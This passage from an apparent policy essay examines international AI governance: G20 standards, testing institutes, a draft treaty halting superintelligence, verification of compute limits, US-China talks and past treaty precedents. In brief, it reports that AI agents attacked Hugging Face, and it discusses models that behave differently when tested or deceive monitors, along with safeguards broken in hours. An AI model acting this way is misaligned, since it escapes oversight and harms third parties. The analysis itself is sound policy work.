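A standard would have to turn these aims into requirements that an inspector could check. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and start private talks instead. The leaders' summit that would adopt the compact is in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

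G20 agreements have no legal force, but governments sometimes turn them into law. In 2010, for example, G20 leaders endorsed the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital against losses, and many countries then wrote them into their own rules. An AI compact could work the same way if the countries that host the leading developers took part.

The United States looks unlikely to join an international compact soon. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Without the United States and China, a compact could restrain most frontier developers only through the markets of the countries that signed.

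### The network of testing institutes

Any of these standards would need tests that work the same way in different countries. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed a network for this purpose in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "Safety", with Britain as coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China has a similar institute but is not a member.

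The network has no authority over developers, and its joint tests have mostly been about methods. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, mainly to improve how institutes run such tests. This is useful groundwork, because companies would not accept a standard if the same model passed in Tokyo and failed in London. But coordinated testing is still far from routine. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they promised only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

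The institutes also differ greatly in resources. Britain's AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, whereas the American institute was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Mythos. Its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They share such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems. This probably makes models harder to misuse, even without an international standard.

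### What passing a test would prove

Standards in aviation rest on an enormous record of flights and accidents. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, then with 95% confidence

true failure rate < about 3/*n*.

Showing that something fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so regulators can measure accident rates and see whether they fall after a new rule.

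Nuclear regulators have far fewer serious accidents to learn from, so they estimate the risk partly by combining the failure rates of components. Suppose a power station loses its outside electricity once in 100 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. The station loses all power about once in a million years if these failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 years if whatever stops one generator always stops the other. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima.

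Neither repeated testing nor multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards works well for advanced AI. Testers could run three million trials on a model, but the resulting failure rate is reliable only if the trials resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Multiplying failure rates can mislead because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive them all. Experience with earlier models is also a limited guide, since the next one may have abilities that none of them had.

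Aviation regulators can also learn from disasters. They grounded the Boeing 737 Max worldwide after two crashes killed 346 people, and required changes before it flew passengers again. Human extinction would leave nobody to revise AI safety standards in this way.

No accepted test can show that a model more capable than its examiners is safe. AISI wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described vulnerabilities in every system AISI had tested. Models' success rate on AISI's tests of self-replication, the ability to make copies of themselves, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had not yet seen evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

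A failed test can be strong evidence of danger, but how reassuring a pass is depends on how many dangerous models the test would catch. Suppose that 30% of models at some level of capability are dangerous, and that safe models always pass. Then

risk after a pass = (0.3 × chance of a miss) / (0.3 × chance of a miss + 0.7).

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
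|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% |
| None | 30% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of dangerous superintelligent models today's tests would catch. A bad test could increase the risk if a government or company treated a passing result as permission to build something it otherwise wouldn't have.

### Checking the developer instead of the model

Regulators can set some standards before solving this problem, because they can already check whether a company protects its models' weights, reports incidents on time and lets independent auditors in.

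The EU's Code of Practice includes requirements of this kind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The paper provides a checklist and compares the requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries. An inspector can work through much of such a list without understanding how the model works internally.

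In September 2026, California enacted the first US state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

Process standards could also have helped OpenAI realise sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to monitor agents closely during tests and be able to stop them quickly would be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

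Regulators currently have little basis for comparing even ordinary AI incidents. If every developer had to report break-ins and near misses in the same format, regulators could start to compare companies and learn which safeguards make such incidents rarer. The most dangerous failures, however, might look nothing like the incidents reported.

The first standards will be crude. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. But a company can also revise a commitment because it has become inconvenient, as many people think Anthropic did with its promise to pause. That is a good reason to let a regulator make the revisions, although companies would still lobby for weaker rules.

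Process standards mainly reduce the risks from theft, misuse and carelessness. If alignment is very hard, a company could pass every audit and still train a system that nobody can control. A stricter standard could require developers to prove beforehand that people could keep control of a model, but as long as no test can provide that proof, the standard would in effect halt development.

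## A treaty to halt superintelligence, and the United States and China

Some people want international law to halt superintelligence directly, rather than as a side effect of a demanding safety standard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. They share the institute's view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

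They want every country to take part, because a halt works only until someone outside it catches up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft limits how much computation a developer can use to train a model:

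| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and can use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The ban on training begins at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes a model has systemic risk, or about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Frontier developers therefore could not train successors to their current models, but people could keep using existing ones. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities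 before training it.

The US and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The Council could change the rules only if all its members agreed, so either government could block stricter limits as well as looser ones. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

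Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and to make sure it was in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had arranged for its destruction to be certified.

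The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". Countries would have to control or prohibit work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across undeclared sites, and faster AI chips. Nobody could teach or publish on a prohibited topic. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

These restrictions could interfere with alignment research, which the halt is supposed to make time for. The main problem is that officials would have to decide whether a new training method counted as safety research or capability research, as they would under the safety exemption in Amodei's waiting period. The limits on computation are a smaller problem, since all 1,601 attempts in Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI researchers would together probably have used fewer than 10²² operations.

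If a country or company broke the rules, the treaty's members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. Members would normally supply no AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join. These measures might well work against a small country, but they would be much weaker against the US or China, because each would depend mainly on the other to enforce the treaty.

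The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and countries have strong controls against misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring. These conditions would be hard to judge, because the experts would have to agree about methods that nobody had tried on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a treaty that leaders can end early if alignment turns out to be easier than feared.

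Such a treaty would give governments a lot of power, including the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who doubt it is coming would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

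### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve under the bill's "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

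Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

It is not entirely clear what the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk also covers systems that only match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor could use current models' benchmark scores to argue that the models are already illegal. A company could answer that none of them met Epoch's standard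 for an employee. MIRI's draft mostly avoids such arguments because inspectors can measure computation without deciding how intelligent a model is.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that without such agreements, an American pause would gain only about six months.

Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill. Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if that happened, but they will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

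### How inspectors could check

Any halt depends on verification, the means by which the parties check that the others are keeping to it. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes an enormous number of calculations, and ordinary computers are far too slow. Developers use thousands of specialised chips that share the work and constantly exchange results. Roughly,

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

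An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single chip would need about 32 years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The table gives the times for larger clusters, along with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find those clusters. The last column is for a run a hundred times larger than the limit.

| H100s | Could governments find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
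|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Registration not required | 2 years | 200 years |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, but it would need years to train a model using about 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty is therefore much better at stopping a secret project from overtaking the frontier than at preventing every violation. The most worrying secret site would have several thousand chips, enough to complete a very large training run in less than a year but perhaps too few for foreign intelligence agencies to notice.

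Verification would involve four kinds of work:

1. Governments find the chips that already exist. Large data centres are visible from the air and use a lot of electricity. For smaller ones, governments can check sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and reward whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory. The supply chain is narrow: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China is developing its own supply chain, so it would have to let inspectors in.
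3. Inspectors check what the registered chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can allow one while largely preventing the other. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.
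4. Governments keep track of the people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so intelligence agencies could monitor them and inspectors could interview them.

The technical report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch about 98%. But a government that wanted to cheat would try to defeat several layers at once, for instance by keeping both its chips and its staff at a secret military site.

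Much of this technology does not exist yet or has had little testing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take two to five years to develop, but their register is due in 120 days. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the data centres for the first few years, which is a lot to ask of two rivals who suspect each other of stealing technology. The draft allows lighter physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This might make the treaty acceptable, but it would leave the obvious hiding places less well monitored.

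### How better algorithms erode the limit

Even if everyone obeyed the limit on computation, it would become less effective as researchers found better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a run at the limit is then equivalent to one that today would take

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ operations.

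After one year, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The equivalent figure would rise to 9 × 10²⁴ after two years and to 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, after about 4.2 years.

The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues took it from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the necessary computation halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The next table uses both ends of that interval. It also shows how far governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit on unregistered clusters to keep it as strict as at the start.

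| Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year | Largest unregistered cluster after 3 years | Years until a run of 10²⁴ matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 H100s | 7.8 |
| 7.6 months (the draft's assumption) | 3 times | 0.6 H100s | 4.2 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 0.1 H100s | 2.8 |

At the draft's rate of progress, one H100 could do more after three years than 16 could at the start. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

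Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

This is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions meant that the threefold gain took two years instead of one, it would be about 8.4 years before a training run at the limit could match one of 10²⁶ operations today. A limit on computation alone would therefore probably hold for years rather than decades. A longer halt depends on controlling what researchers learn, which is harder for inspectors to verify than the number of chips.

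The draft has another gap, which has widened since Scher and colleagues published it. It limits training but leaves people largely free to use existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much. In November 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If current models can find better algorithms, letting companies use them freely would help undermine the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive. A treaty signed today would probably need some of those controls.

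### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government supports a halt. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but he also opposes a slowdown. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that week, he told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

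Chinese state media were just as hostile to a slowdown proposed by an American company. The Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*), and China's commerce ministry also criticised it (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The complaint is partly justified, because the essay also asked for tighter export controls on China. The Global Times still acknowledged the danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

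Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as inspectors could track them. This would give China a reason to sign, but the US would give up one of its main advantages.

The suspicion goes back several years. Officials from both countries met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway systems as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

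The two countries still reached one agreement that year, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of unofficial talks between experts for the agreement. Such talks continued in 2026. Samm Sacks, who took part in several in Beijing and Shanghai that summer, said they reinforced her view that the two countries have a lot of common ground on AI.

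At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, a quick warning through the channel might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a government that relied on its companies' reports might warn the other side too late.

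In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

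Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to make sure "AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

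The military promise could make an accidental war less likely, but it would do nothing about a model that escaped from a company's laboratory. Neither government has agreed to limit training. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its controls on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

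### Can the leader afford to slow down?

People who want the US to act more cautiously sometimes argue that its lead gives it time to do so. If American developers are seven months ahead, they could spend up to seven months on safety and still finish first. Export controls would add time by widening the lead, which is why Amodei's plan combines them with pacing.

Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He told reporters in September that the US was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above Epoch's average of seven months, and that the leader should not open up its technology to the other side. A bigger problem for the cautious argument is that American companies are only a few months apart, so none of them can use the national lead to slow down without falling behind the others. The lead can also be used only once, so if developers used it in 2026, they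 might not have it when models became more dangerous.

A law that bound every American developer would solve the first of these problems. It could reduce the second by saving the longest delay for when models were close to dangerous capability. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if there were fewer new American models to learn from. But seven months is much less than the years of research MIRI wants.

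Trump's main argument against restraint is that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent adds that American companies need to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a slowdown would give the lead to a government that might use superintelligence to dominate the world.

However, if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, finishing first does not bring victory. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 20% if the US races and finishes first. If it pauses for a year and still finishes first, the chance is 10%, but if China overtakes it during the pause, the chance is 25%. These numbers are invented. The pause reduces extinction risk as long as

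chance that China overtakes < (20 − 10) / (25 − 10), or about 67%.

If Chinese developers were no more dangerous than racing American ones, the pause would reduce extinction risk no matter how likely China was to take the lead. So people who fear losing the lead mostly fear something other than extinction, such as permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who considers such rule nearly as bad as extinction could reasonably choose to race even if racing made extinction more likely.

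That reasoning applies to a pause by one side. It is much weaker against a halt that both countries keep, because neither would overtake the other. Supporters of racing can reply that China might cheat, which is a serious concern for a long halt given the weaknesses in verification. It is less serious for a halt of a year or two, because algorithms would have less time to improve enough to make small secret projects dangerous. Trust would still be difficult because, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes, China is close enough behind the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

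### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to restrain the race without a treaty, through an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. If a country thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, it could sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the situation between the great powers.

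Deterrence has the advantage that rivals don't need to sign anything or trust each other. It also gives countries a reason not to race, whether or not their leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

Its great weakness is that nobody can be sure when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that will lead to superintelligence may look like any other, and an important new algorithm may not be visible at all. If a country waits too long, sabotage may come too late. If it acts too soon, it may start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary model. Suppose that a country watches 50 large training runs a year and has a 1% chance of wrongly judging each one to be a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then

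1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold, because leaders who are unsure what would provoke an attack have a reason to stay well short of it. A country could also respond to a doubtful case by disrupting a single training run instead of bombing anything. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that rivals explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to reduce misunderstandings.

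Those measures would make deterrence safer, but they would also make it more like a treaty. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are running, which is most of what MIRI's draft would require. The draft also relies on deterrence, since moving chips into declared facilities makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. The biggest difference is that a treaty would set the maximum size of a training run in advance, whereas under deterrence alone each country would have to guess what its rival would tolerate.

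## What past agreements on dangerous technologies achieved

A treaty to halt superintelligence would have no exact precedent, but scientists and governments have agreed to restrain other dangerous technologies. These agreements include a research pause that nobody is known to have broken and a weapons ban that one superpower violated on a huge scale. They addressed harms very different from human extinction, so they are better evidence about whether rivals keep agreements than about whether an agreement could make AI safe.

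### Asilomar and the pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned him of the danger, and Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974, a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

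The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media. The participants voted overwhelmingly to let most of the research resume, as long as each experiment had enough containment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside one. They also recommended putting off a few experiments that seemed too dangerous whatever the precautions.

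Nobody enforced the pause. The guidelines that followed had more force, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the research and made compliance a condition of its grants. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace's (2015) case study for MIRI, companies were free to ignore the guidelines but apparently always followed them.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the pause and two known breaches of the guidelines. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned two rat genes using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. One of them destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but the laboratory did not mention the breach at its press conference in May. The public learned of it from a journalist in September. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California,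 Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The San Francisco breach stayed hidden from the public for months, so the absence of known violations is slightly weaker evidence that scientists observed the pause.

The feared dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop when they agree to, but because the danger was so small, it cannot show that their rules would have prevented a disaster.

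There are different explanations for why the scientists complied. Grace stresses informal social pressure, since scientists observed the pause before any funder required it. The field was also small, and its members feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night of the conference, a law professor frightened many of them by explaining who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone. The pause was also fairly limited, covering only some kinds of experiment and lasting about seven months. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have complied as well with heavier restrictions. He compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps, which is much easier than accepting a permanent limit on the engine. By that reasoning, Asilomar is a better precedent for a short delay in training AI models than for a decades-long halt.

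The conference also had weaknesses that AI companies share. Scientists tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's, and Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. An essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence at first but caused distrust in the long run.

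### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises the first five countries to build nuclear weapons as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

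Only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first 50 years, and no country produced nuclear weapons while the treaty and its inspections applied to it, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq, which was a member, ran a large secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

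The gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved, because Kennedy was giving a warning and alliances also discouraged countries from building bombs. Several of the countries most able to build one, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection, which partly substituted for having their own weapons. Alliances also gave the United States influence over its allies. South Korea began work towards a bomb in the early 1970s, then ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure. The alliance got South Korea into the treaty, and the treaty then let inspectors in, so both deserve credit. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear ambitions without a formal American guarantee, so alliances cannot explain every case.

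Statistical studies have not settled how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varying results and examines whether statistics can answer the question at all. Almost every country joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison. No reliable figure separates the treaty's effect from that of alliances.

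The treaty also did little to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, which were already ahead. Both kept building, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The NPT is therefore an encouraging precedent for keeping other countries out of an AI race, but a poor one for getting the United States and China to stop.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

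The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature. A year later, it founded Biopreparat, an agency that developed biological weapons alongside cures and antidotes. At its peak, the Soviet programme was the largest in the world, employing between 25,000 and 32,000 people at 20 to 30 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total at about 70,000 in *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. His figure includes about 10,000 scientists who worked on weapons against crops and livestock, which may account for part of the difference.

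Other governments knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons program. A history quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not leave until October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat began. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, according to a paper from the US military's National Defense University.

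The Soviet Union thus hid at least as many workers as there are AI researchers whom intelligence agencies would monitor under MIRI's draft treaty. Large data centres would be harder to hide than laboratories, but if a government controls what its employees know and where they travel, whistleblowers alone may take many years to expose it.

It is hard to find a major programme that the Biological Weapons Convention ended. The United States had already decided in 1969 to give up its offensive biological weapons, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. Supporters can point out that governments no longer openly claim a right to these weapons, and that the stigma may have discouraged some from starting programmes. But biological weapons are also slow and hard to control, which gives generals military reasons to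 prefer other weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and consumption of CFCs and similar gases on a fixed timetable. *Montreal Protocol*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that the treaty also requires countries to report data, sets out how to deal with those that miss their targets, and helps developing countries comply.

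The UN Environment Programme's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. It projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring ozone-depleting gases in the air. This works even if a government falsifies its production records, because the gases spread beyond its borders. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

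The 2025 ozone hole would have been more than a million square miles larger if the stratosphere had held as much chlorine as it did 25 years earlier, a scientist says in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). That comparison probably understates the Montreal Protocol's benefit, since chlorine would have kept rising if CFC production had continued to grow. CFCs and many of their replacements also warm the climate. IGSD, a group that campaigns for cutting these gases, estimates in its fact sheet *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) that doing so will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century.

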